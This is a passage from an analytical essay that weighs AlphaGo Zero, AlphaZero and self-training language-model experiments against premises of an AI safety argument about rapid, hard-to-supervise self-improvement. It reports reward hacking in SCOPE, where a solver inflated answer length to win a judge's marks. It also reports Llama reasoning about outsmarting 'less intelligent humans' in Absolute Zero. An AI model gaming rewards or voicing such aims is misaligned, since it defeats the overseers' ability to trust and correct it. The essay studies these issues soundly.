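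DeepMind then trained a larger network for about 40 days and 29 million games, and rated it against earlier programs on the Elo scale, where the gap between two ratings predicts the result of a match. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 and AlphaGo Lee 3,739. AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 in online games, reached 4,858. On the usual form of the scale, a player who is d points ahead should score

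1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the available points. A gap of 200 gives 76%, close to the 75% that Silver and colleagues quote. The gap between AlphaGo Zero and Master was 327. Dividing by 400 gives 0.8175, 10 to the power of −0.8175 is about 0.152, and 1 / 1.152 is about 87%. In a 100-game match, AlphaGo Zero won 89–11. The agreement is better evidence than it looks, because the ratings came from games at five seconds a move and the match allowed two hours.

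The two comparisons test different versions of the ceiling premise. The imitating network had no chance to improve through self-play, so its defeat shows only that copying people is a poor way to surpass them. Master is a harder test of the premise because it began with human games and then trained by self-play with the same algorithm. Its loss suggests that starting from human games gives no lasting advantage in Go and may even be a handicap. The loss doesn't establish whether it is a handicap, because Master also used position features designed by people and quick random playouts, and AlphaGo Zero used neither.

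None of these matches involved a person. The claim that AlphaGo Zero is superhuman is based on its wins against programs that had beaten the best people. With margins of 100–0 and 60–0, that evidence is strong enough. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) concluded that the method is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge", which seems right for Go.

Much of the program's strength came from search. When the trained network played its first choice without looking ahead, its rating was only 3,055, a little below that of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. Search added over 2,000 points. The program's superhuman play therefore depended both on the network's learned ability to choose strong moves and on a search procedure that people wrote.

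### AlphaZero and the meaning of "four hours"

DeepMind next removed most of what was specific to Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which used the same algorithm and almost the same settings for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero did not exploit the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, so nothing the program learned about chess helped it at shogi.

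In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest existing programs, after four hours of training. It passed Elmo, the champion shogi program, in under two hours and, in Go, AlphaGo Lee in eight. Newspapers emphasized the four hours, which is accurate as elapsed time but misleading as a measure of effort. DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate the practice games and another 64 to train the network. Generating games for four hours therefore took 20,000 chip-hours, or over two years on a single chip.

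AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, taking 0.4 seconds a move. If a typical game lasts 200 moves, that is about 12 years of continuous play, which DeepMind fit into three days by running about 1,500 games at once. A professional playing five games a day would need about 2,700 years to play as many.

The quoted times also exclude preparation. DeepMind tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings using a network from a preliminary run, then retuned them for the 40-day run using the network from the three-day run. AlphaZero used these settings too, and its design drew on what the team had learned from building its predecessors.

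Elapsed time is still the right measure for the speed premise, because people who supervise a training run have four hours to notice what is happening, however many chips it uses. Chip-hours also matter, since they limit who can do this and how often, and few organisations had 5,000 such chips in 2017.

Chess players mostly argued about whether the match against Stockfish had been fair. After nine hours of training, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, objected that giving each side one minute per move made Stockfish's time management useless, since it normally saves time for critical moments. He also pointed out that the version was a year old and that DeepMind had given it too little memory for the number of processor threads it was using. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained about the difference in hardware.

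DeepMind answered its critics with a rerun, published in 2018. It gave a newer version of Stockfish 32 times as much memory, a database of solved endgames, and three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Counting a draw as half a point, its score fell from 64% to about 57%, and its lead under the Elo formula fell from about 100 points to about 50. The conditions mattered, as critics had said, but they didn't explain the whole result. The rerun didn't fully resolve the complaint about hardware, because AlphaZero still used four chips of a kind that Stockfish was not designed to use. People had made similar objections about shogi, but AlphaZero again won about nine games in ten.

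The safety argument depends little on the size of AlphaZero's lead. Chess programs had been stronger than people for about a decade, so AlphaZero must have passed the best people before it passed Stockfish. It went from random moves to superhuman play within hours, but then its improvement levelled off, and this plateau deserves more attention than it got. Motohiro Isozaki, who wrote part of the software behind Elmo, observed that AlphaZero's shogi rating stopped growing at 100 to 200 points above Elmo's.

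*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which had less built-in knowledge. AlphaZero's search used the actual rules to work out what position would follow each move. MuZero learned its own model of what would follow and planned with that. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and set a new standard on 57 Atari video games, although it never did well on a handful of them. MuZero still needed the rules for training, because it practised on the real games, where a human-written program applied the rules and reported the score.

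### One training run against decades of research

AlphaZero rose from beginner to superhuman level in an afternoon, while the whole field took decades to make similar progress in some other games. AI Impacts (2020), a research group that studies the future of AI, compiled histories of several games. Programs took over 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level at English draughts. They took about 21 years to get from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020).

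AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to surpassing the best human players. The period runs from 1957, when a program had a rating of about 800, typical of a human beginner, to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2,902 and passed the highest human rating. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match does not establish a higher rating. The 1957 date is uncertain because it comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find.

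*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) finds that programs had passed beginner level by 1987 and surpassed the best people in 2017, a span of over 30 years. The early evidence is poor here too, because the first Go programs rarely entered tournaments and so had no ratings.

Forty-nine years is about 100,000 times as long as four hours, but this compares the time taken to invent a method with the time taken to run it. Most of those years went on building better computers and discovering which ideas worked. Once researchers had a method that worked for Go, they needed only small changes to make it work for chess and shogi, although the skill itself did not carry over. The ease of adapting the method is the best support that games give the speed premise. The decades of slow progress are the better guide to a new field where nobody yet has a working method, but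 people should expect fast progress in a field similar to one that AI has already mastered.

The slow progress of earlier programs did not give much warning either. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, recalls that Go programs had been stuck at strong amateur level for years before AlphaGo. Specialists thought that even grandmaster-level play was at least ten years off. If a regulator had asked them in early 2015, their answer would have been proved wrong within about a year. But the surprise was the method's timing, and the programs that first surpassed the champions still drew on human games. Self-play from scratch came afterwards, when people already knew that machines could win. In these games, no self-taught system went beyond all human players in a single run at something its makers had thought no machine could do.

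### How much people built in

*Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) sets out in full the objection that AlphaGo Zero was not a blank slate. Gary Marcus argues that a thinker's abilities depend on its built-in procedures, ways of representing a problem, and knowledge, as well as on its experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing but experience. DeepMind's programs came with a tree search, a network structure suited to patterns that recur across a board, the rules of the game, and, for Go, the board's symmetries. Most of the people who built AlphaGo Zero knew Go well, and one was a former European champion. Marcus thinks they chose the right structure partly because of what they knew.

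He supports this with an earlier DeepMind program that learned Atari games from the pixels on the screen, without search or built-in rules. He guesses that it would have failed at Go, and infers that search and built-in rules explain part of AlphaGo Zero's success. The inference is plausible, but it rests on an untested guess.

DeepMind had disclosed much of this. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge built into AlphaGo Zero, including the rules, the scoring, the grid and the symmetries, and claim only that it uses no domain knowledge beyond these. DeepMind's later programs used less of this knowledge. AlphaZero did not use the symmetries and still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days 60–40. MuZero did not use the rules in its search. Marcus had also predicted that a system that could play both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than either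 existing program, and MuZero played both with a single algorithm.

The search, which Marcus considers the most important item, remained in every revision. He is right that these systems did not begin from nothing. But the ceiling premise is only that human examples set no upper limit, which is compatible with built-in search. Telling a program how to look ahead doesn't limit how well it can play, just as teaching children long division doesn't limit the size of the numbers they can divide.

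Marcus's objection weakens the reach premise more. If success depends on people finding the right structure for each kind of problem, then a victory at Go is little evidence of what AI can do in medicine or war. Marcus allowed that DeepMind's methods might suffice for other games with two players, full information, no luck, and one side's gain equal to the other's loss, but he saw no reason for confidence beyond that. He noted that the Go program might have to retrain from scratch to play on a board of another size, or to play to lose, and he found no evidence that it could apply what it had learned in one game to another.

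Later work showed that training could overcome the obstacle of hidden information. Canaan and colleagues describe an OpenAI program that learned Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five see only part of the map. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, although the rules limited which characters each side could use. OpenAI could still train the program in the game itself, and each match had a clear winner.

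### Whether people can follow what the program learned

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked inside the network for a broad range of concepts that human players use. They found many of them, and could identify when in training and where in the network each appeared. AlphaZero had therefore arrived at some of the same ideas as human players without ever seeing a human game. This overlap matters because the oversight premise would be hard to deny if AlphaZero's reasoning had nothing in common with human chess.

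A search for human concepts can find only what people already know. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses but people don't know. They searched its internal activity for patterns that accounted for its plans, and kept those that contained something found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones and that another AI program could learn from examples. For each remaining concept, they collected chess positions in which AlphaZero's choice depended on it.

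Four grandmasters served as pupils: the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve a set of these puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's moves and some of its calculations for the same positions, and finally tried new puzzles built on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

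| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The numbers are small, and the fourth player solved only one more puzzle. No comparison group took both tests without studying AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the gain may come from practice with unusual puzzles or from an easier second set.

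One position shows what the grandmasters were missing. White has a bishop to develop, and the grandmaster moved it straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where it attacked a knight and Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn weakens the shelter around Black's king, which makes up for the move that the detour seems to waste. In one line, this weakness lets White give up the queen several moves later and come out ahead, while the same sacrifice loses without the detour. After seeing the calculation, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained the weakness it provoked.

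Other lessons failed. One concept involved giving up material in return for space, and the grandmaster who studied it did no better afterwards. The grandmaster had found AlphaZero's move in one of the early puzzles but rejected its move in a later one, because Black seemed able to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues noticed that players often mentioned the right move in their comments and then chose another, perhaps out of habit. They suspect that human players rely on rules of thumb about which ideas suit which positions, while AlphaZero never acquired those rules.

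These results give more reason to hope that people can understand superhuman systems than that people can supervise them. They refute the extreme view that a superhuman system's knowledge must be beyond people. They don't show how much of that knowledge people could learn, because Schut and colleagues had already discarded the concepts that another program could not learn. The teaching also required access to the internals of a finished system and a lot of time from some of the best players alive.

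Supervision would be harder still. In these positions, which the researchers had picked for their difficulty, the grandmasters agreed with only a quarter of AlphaZero's choices before they were taught. If each move had needed a grandmaster's approval, blocking every unfamiliar one would have lost much of what made the system better, and approving them all would have provided no check. Seeing AlphaZero's reasoning did help the grandmasters. Karlsson describes something similar in Go, where human play became more inventive around the time of the release of Leela Zero, a free program that players used to build tools showing its calculations.

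A long record of wins can partly substitute for understanding, but it covers only the situations that came up, and researchers have since found ways to beat superhuman Go programs. The grandmasters were trying to learn good moves, not to find a bad one hidden among them, which is closer to what a safety reviewer does. For the oversight premise, games provide evidence that experts struggle to judge a stronger system move by move, but almost none about how often they would catch a serious fault.

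### What the results depend on

The rules of these games are complete and exact. AlphaGo Zero could search dozens of moves ahead because the rules determine exactly what position each move produces. A small error at each step would have made such a long sequence of predictions worthless. MuZero showed that a system can sometimes learn the rules well enough to plan with them, but it had unlimited practice on the exact game, which someone planning a drug trial can't get.

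The simulator is also perfect, because a game of Go on a computer is a real game of Go. Each of the 4.9 million practice games was as valid as a tournament game for learning how Go works. Tesauro saw in the 1990s that the lack of such a simulator would be a problem in other fields. He suggested using TD-Gammon's method for robot control and financial trading, but warned that it might struggle where there was no way to calculate an action's results and where data were scarce.

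A game of Go also has a clear winner, although DeepMind had to do some work to define one for training. Under the scoring rules people use, the result is not well defined if play stops before the boundaries between territories are settled. Human players can resolve this by agreement, but a program that starts with random moves cannot. DeepMind therefore trained its program under different scoring rules that give a result for any position, and went back to the Chinese rules for tournaments and tests. The substitution changed very little in Go. It would be much riskier in a hospital, where something a computer could score would have to replace "the patient is better off".

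Silver and Hassabis hoped to apply similar techniques to what they called structured problems, such as protein folding, saving energy and finding new materials. Energy use is at least easy to measure. Other tasks meet only some of the conditions, but better simulators and scores can narrow the gap, and engineers are working on them. MuZero's first practical use was on a task of this kind, video compression. In 2022 DeepMind reported that a version of MuZero that decided how finely to compress each frame had reduced the data YouTube needed by an average of 4% without lowering the quality. This was a useful gain, but far more modest than AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over an earlier version of AlphaGo.

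Losing these games also did no harm. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, and its early moves were almost random. A system meant to control a power grid or treat patients would have to learn from its failures somewhere other than on a real grid or real patients.

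## Experiments on language models that train themselves

A language model can learn to solve equations without an opponent by attempting the same problem many times and learning from the attempts that succeed. This requires problems and a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. At first, people provided both the problems and an automatic check of the answers. Later, the models wrote their own problems, and by 2026 several research groups had also stopped using the automatic check.

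### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed how much a model could improve without copying worked solutions. To train the model, called R1-Zero, DeepSeek started with a large language model that had learned only to continue text and gave it mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with tests. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the model put its reasoning and its answer in separate, marked sections.

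The learning method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 2 of 8 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Most of the later systems also use GRPO, which is one reason they need problems that are neither too easy nor too hard.

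On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students, R1-Zero's success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. During training, its answers grew much longer and it began to recheck its own steps. Its answers also mixed languages and were hard to read, so DeepSeek used some readable examples to build R1, the version for release.

### Absolute Zero

R1-Zero still relied on people for its problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had the same model write the problems and solve them. Each problem involves a small Python program, an input and the output. The model sees part of this and has to work out the rest. Given a program that doubles every number in a list and the input 1, 2, 3, it should predict 2, 4, 6. Given the program and the output, it should find an input that produces that output. In the third kind of problem, it gets a short description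 and some pairs of inputs and outputs, and has to write a program that also works on pairs it has not seen.

A code interpreter checks the work of both roles. It runs each proposed program to find the right answer, so the proposer can set a problem without knowing the solution. The system rejects programs that crash, load certain risky software packages, or give different results when run twice. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it.

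The solver earns 1 for a right answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1; otherwise r = 1 − s

If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, s is 0.25 and the proposer earns 0.75. If none succeed, or all do, it earns 0. Zhao and colleagues write that problems of moderate difficulty earn the most. A problem solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875, but the solver often fails all eight attempts at a problem that hard, and the proposer then earns 0. With eight attempts, each with a chance q of success, the proposer's average reward is 1 − (1 − q)⁸ − q. This is 0.29 when q is 5%, 0.50 when q is 50%, and highest, at 0.65, when q is about 26%.

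Zhao and colleagues tried this on several open models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. A "7B" model has 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The coder versions had already received extra training on program code. The table gives average scores, in per cent, before and after training. The overall score is the average of the mathematics and coding scores.

| Starting model | Mathematics | Overall |
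|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B coder | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B coder | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B coder | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

The two 7B Qwen models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, although they had practised only on programs. Similar models that other groups had trained on human-written coding problems gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics. Larger coder models gained more overall, with gains of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. The 7B coder model scored 50.4 overall, beating the best earlier model of its size, which scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 human-written mathematics problems.

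Two other figures from the same experiments make the result less striking. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the ordinary 7B model, which had conventional training on human data, scored 46.7, almost the same as the self-trained version's 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and not the proposer, the score still reached 45.4. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from practising on problems whose answers could be reliably checked, and only a fifth from learning to set better problems.

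The Llama model sometimes produced worrying reasoning. In one example, it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment", said they had seen several cases, and concluded that such systems still need oversight. The solver's reward depended only on the answer and its format, so nothing in the training discouraged such remarks. They may have come from fiction in Llama's original training text. Nobody can say whether self-play made them more common without a count of how often the model wrote them before self-play began.

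### AlphaProof

AlphaProof's proof checker, for the formal language Lean, is a stricter verifier than a code interpreter. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. A language model translated about a million human-written problems into tens of millions of Lean statements, including many versions of each problem. Bad translations did little harm because AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, and either result was a true theorem it could learn from.

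On the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated many variants of the problem, trained on them, and tried again. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate DeepMind program solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, more than most contestants but one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof did not work under contest conditions, because people had translated the problems into Lean by hand and it took up to three days on a problem, while contestants have nine hours for all six.

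### Training without a verifier

Few useful tasks have a checker as good as Lean. R-Zero, a 2025 system, replaced the checker with a majority vote. One copy of a model writes questions, a second copy answers each one several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. The first copy is rewarded most when about half of the second copy's answers match the most common one.

Whether R-Zero improves a model depends on which tests are used. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, ran it on Qwen3-8B-Base, a newer Alibaba model, and the model's average over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 49.9 to 53.7. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, ran it on the same model, and the average over a different set of tests fell from 33.95 to 32.59. The model got better at competition mathematics but worse at following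 instructions and at conversation.

G-Zero uses neither a vote nor a judge. One model, the proposer, writes a question and a hint, and another, the generator, answers the question without seeing the hint. The training program then calculates how much less likely that answer would have been with the hint in view:

δ = average over the answer's tokens of [log P(token | question) − log P(token | question and hint)]

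Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. If the average log-probability is −1.0 without the hint and −1.2 with it, δ is 0.2. A large δ suggests that the question was hard and the hint contained information the generator lacked, so the proposer receives a larger reward. Training then raises the probability of the answers the generator gives with hints relative to those it gives without them.

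After two rounds, the average score rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for a Llama model. These gains are small, and the method has a serious gap because nothing checks whether a hint is true. A false hint stated confidently can change an answer as much as a useful fact. Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method improves, but the proof assumes that the hinted answer is usually the better one.

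*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) returns to using a model as the judge, but gives it criteria to mark against. A challenger model reads a Wikipedia article and sets a task based on it, such as writing a long answer or a plan. The solver cannot see the article and must search for information. A frozen copy of the original model reads the article, lists the points a good answer should contain, and marks the solver's answer against them. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters gained between 5.4 and 10.4 points on eight tests of open-ended work. Training on about 9,000 human-chosen prompts instead gave slightly worse results for two of the models and slightly better results for the third.

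Kwan and colleagues also tested two safeguards by removing each in turn from the training of Qwen3-8B, whose score rose from 37.7 to 43.1 with both in place. One safeguard rejected tasks that had little to do with the article. Without it, the challenger drifted towards generic questions that still earned a reward, and the solver finished at 37.4. The other penalised long answers. Without it, the solver wrote longer and longer replies, because the judge tended to give them higher marks, and its score fell to 32.8. This is reward hacking, in which a system earns more reward without doing the task better. Both weakened versions stayed close to the full system for two rounds and fell behind only in the third, so a reviewer who compared scores after the second round would have had little reason to stop either. This result, from a small model with simple faults, gives the oversight premise some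 support.

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) also trained the judge in *J-Zero*. They reasoned that a fixed judge eventually cannot distinguish the solver's good answers from its better ones, and the solver then stops learning from the reward. In each round, their judge learns from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how a model produced it. The solver's answer should be better than the challenger's, because the challenger has been trained only to set tasks, and an answer assembled from smaller parts should be better than one written in a single pass.

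To check these assumptions, Chu and colleagues showed the pairs to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger commercial model. Its judgments matched the first assumption in 88% of comparisons at the start and about 66% later. They matched the second in only 21% of comparisons in the first round, so most of those labels were wrong, but in more than half from the fourth round on. A 4B model still gained 9.5 points on tasks with checkable answers and 11.2 on open-ended ones after ten rounds. With the judge frozen, its final scores were 1.7 and 4.4 points lower, respectively.

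The most ambitious of these systems, *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), writes whole training environments, not just questions. A model writes Python programs that act as small games or sets of tools, with rules, scoring and several turns of play, then practises in them with and without a hint. The reward for writing an environment is the difference between the two scores, so an environment where the model scores 0.8 with the hint and 0.3 without it gets a reward of 0.5, and an impossible one gets 0. With a 30B model, *SPADE* beat the best method that used a fixed set of environments by an average of 5.3 points over eight tests.

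### What "zero data" leaves out

Absolute Zero, R-Zero, G-Zero and J-Zero each start with a model already trained on an enormous amount of human writing, although they describe their methods as learning from zero data. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, but a language model with random settings would produce gibberish. None of its programs would run, and a proposer would never earn a reward.

Some of the systems take in more human material during training. SCOPE uses Wikipedia, and SPADE uses documents from a large collection of the kind used for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text. J-Zero's judge starts as an existing reward model that other researchers trained on preferences people helped to collect. "Without human data" is therefore accurate only in the sense that people wrote none of the problems or answers in the final stage of training.

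The text a model was first trained on also affects how much it gains. With the same recipe, Absolute Zero added 10.2 points to the 7B Qwen coder and only 3.2 to Llama. *Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao, Li and colleagues, rewarded a Qwen mathematics model at random, whether or not its answers were right, and its score on a standard test still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models showed no similar gain. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out habits that the Qwen model already had. The self-play experiments rely heavily on Qwen models, so some of their gains may have the same explanation. It can't explain all of them, because SCOPE also added 7.8 points to OLMo-3, a model from a different family.

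This is a fair objection to the name but a weaker one to the ceiling premise. AlphaGo Master started with human games and still became far stronger than any human player. The premise would be in doubt only if self-training could only bring out what a model had already learned from people.

### Why the loops stall

AlphaGo Zero became stronger when trained for 40 days instead of three, but language models that train themselves often stop improving after two or three rounds. In Chu and colleagues' tests, R-Zero and G-Zero both did best after the second round and then declined. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, report the same pattern for a related method in which models learn from their own most trusted answers. By the third round, a 1.5B mathematics model's score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and a 7B model's from 45.3 to 50.6. More rounds added little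 or made the models worse. Yu, Liang and colleagues write that Absolute Zero often levels off quickly too, although Zhao and colleagues found that their 7B and 14B models were still improving after 200 training steps. Researchers presenting a new method have a reason to show that older ones stall, but several groups have now reported it.

One cause is a lack of variety, because a model asked to invent problems tends to produce the kinds it already knows well. Yu, Mou and colleagues asked several leading models for 1,000 queries each and measured their variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds a collection contains. GPT-5.5 scored 11.1 and DeepSeek-V4 12.0, while a set of only 175 human-written examples scored 20.0. If the proposer keeps returning to a dozen kinds of problem, the solver soon masters them and learns nothing more because all its attempts succeed.

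A loop without a verifier can also reinforce its own mistakes. Suppose R-Zero's solver answers a question ten times, giving 14 six times and 12 four times. Training then makes 14 more likely, even if the right answer is 12. The next vote may be eight to two, which makes the error look more certain. Models used as judges also make mistakes. Yu, Mou and colleagues tested nine models on pairs of answers in which the worse one was longer, more neatly formatted or more confident in tone. Without a list of criteria, DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the better answer only 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. With a list, it did so 75% of the time.

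Most proposed remedies add information from outside the loop. Yu, Liang and colleagues added human data, between 1% and 5% of a set of 232,000 questions, as examples for the challenger and practice for the solver. The 8B model averaged 53.7 with R-Zero alone, 55.1 with 1% of the set added and 56.7 with 5%. A model trained on the whole set scored 56.0. SCOPE and SPADE instead use documents, so that the challenger has information the solver lacks. Liu and colleagues argue that without such information a model cannot set challenges beyond its own knowledge.

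J-Zero's remedy is to keep improving the judge, and its scores were still rising after the tenth round. This is encouraging, but each round trains the solver for only 15 steps, or 150 in all, while AlphaGo Zero's network took 700,000 steps in its three-day run. The comparison is rough because the two systems' steps differ in size, but ten rounds without a decline do not prove that a loop can run indefinitely. Chu and colleagues also tested no models larger than 8B parameters.

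These remedies suggest that the loops run short of new information before they run short of computing power. This counts against the strong form of the safety argument, in which a system needs only time and computing power to surpass people. It counts less against the weak form, because a company that wants a more capable model can supply the documents.

### New ability or better odds

The more basic dispute is whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model anything new, or only makes it more likely to give its best answer first. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt independently has a chance q of success, pass@k is 1 − (1 − q)^k.

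In a hypothetical test with two problems, a model before training solves the first in 50% of attempts and the second in 5%. After training, it solves the first in 95% of attempts and never solves the second.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1, first problem | 50% | 95% |
| pass@1, second problem | 5% | 0% |
| pass@1, average | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| pass@50, average | 96% | 50% |

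With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores far higher. With 50 attempts, the untrained model solves almost everything, while the trained model still solves only half, because training made it more reliable on one problem but unable to solve the other.

Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the original models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. The researchers concluded that current methods mostly help a model find solutions it could already reach, and narrow the range of what it tries. They also found that training a model on a stronger model's reasoning does extend what it can solve. Some of them also worked on Absolute Zero.

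One reply is that with a large k, a model can succeed by luck. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of hitting it at least once in 1,024 tries. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if the answer was right and another model judged the reasoning to be right too. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME problems even at large k. Yue, Chen and colleagues had anticipated the objection and checked solutions to some of the hardest problems by hand. They found that the original models had usually produced at least one sound argument.

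Another reply is that the training runs were too short. *ProRL* (2025), by researchers at Nvidia, trained a 1.5B model for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model reliably solved some puzzles that the original model failed however many times it tried. When the models were allowed many attempts per problem, the gains were smallest on tasks where the original was already good, and the trained model did worse on some mathematics tests. Together, these papers suggest that short training on familiar problems mainly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, while long training on unfamiliar problems can add new abilities. The evidence for new abilities comes mostly from puzzles, and from a model that had already learned by copying R1.

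This dispute may matter less for safety than it seems to. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task in 12% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes it in 82%. The improved model has learned no new skill, but it can now do work that it usually failed at before, and testers might well have judged the earlier version harmless. Testers would get better warning if they gave a model many attempts at each dangerous task instead of one.

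### How the gains compare with those in Go

The Elo formula puts the gains of language models and Go programs on roughly the same scale, if one treats a set of test problems as an opponent of fixed strength. The 7B coder's rise from 40.2% to 50.4% under Absolute Zero then equals about 70 points, and R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 71.0% on the AIME equals about 450. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and finished more than 1,400 points above the program that beat Lee Sedol. Test problems vary in difficulty, which probably makes the language models' gains look smaller than they are, but AlphaGo Zero's margin is about 20 times Absolute Zero's gain, so a large gap would remain even if these estimates were well off.

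None of the small self-taught models approached the best people either. J-Zero's 8B model solved 15.9% of the 2025 AIME problems after training, up from 9.0%, while the best school students get full marks. These experiments also give little support to the premise that self-improving AI will surpass people quickly. The runs were short, but they either ended when the models stopped improving or should have ended then.

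The leading commercial models are stronger at mathematics. In July 2025 a version of Google's Gemini reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. That December OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had solved every problem on the 2025 AIME. The best models of late 2026 are even stronger and now work on research mathematics.

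The companies that make these models credit reinforcement learning with much of their improvement. In 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, its first model trained to reason at length, and said that its performance rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. xAI said in 2025 that it had trained Grok 4 using reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining. Google credited new reinforcement learning methods for Gemini's medal, but said it had also given the model a collection of good human solutions. In these statements, none of the companies said how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning alone.

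They do not describe closed loops like Absolute Zero's either. Liu and colleagues report that major laboratories have considered spending over a billion dollars a year on training environments, and that start-ups have raised large sums to build them. If models could already set themselves all the problems they needed, laboratories and investors would have little reason to pay people so much to build these environments.

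## Tests of transfer to new tasks and unfamiliar situations

AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go in three days but learned nothing else. The main counterargument to the safety argument is that a gain made in one closed environment is little evidence of gains in any other, so fast learning in Go is no reason to expect fast learning in medicine, finance or war. If that is right, the reach premise holds only where people deliberately train a system for a dangerous task, or use it for one anyway.

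People use "transfer" for three things, which need separate tests because success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. A trained system may do a new task without further training. The method that produced the system may work again when people use it to train a system on the new task. Or a system may still perform well at its original task in unusual situations, which researchers call robustness.

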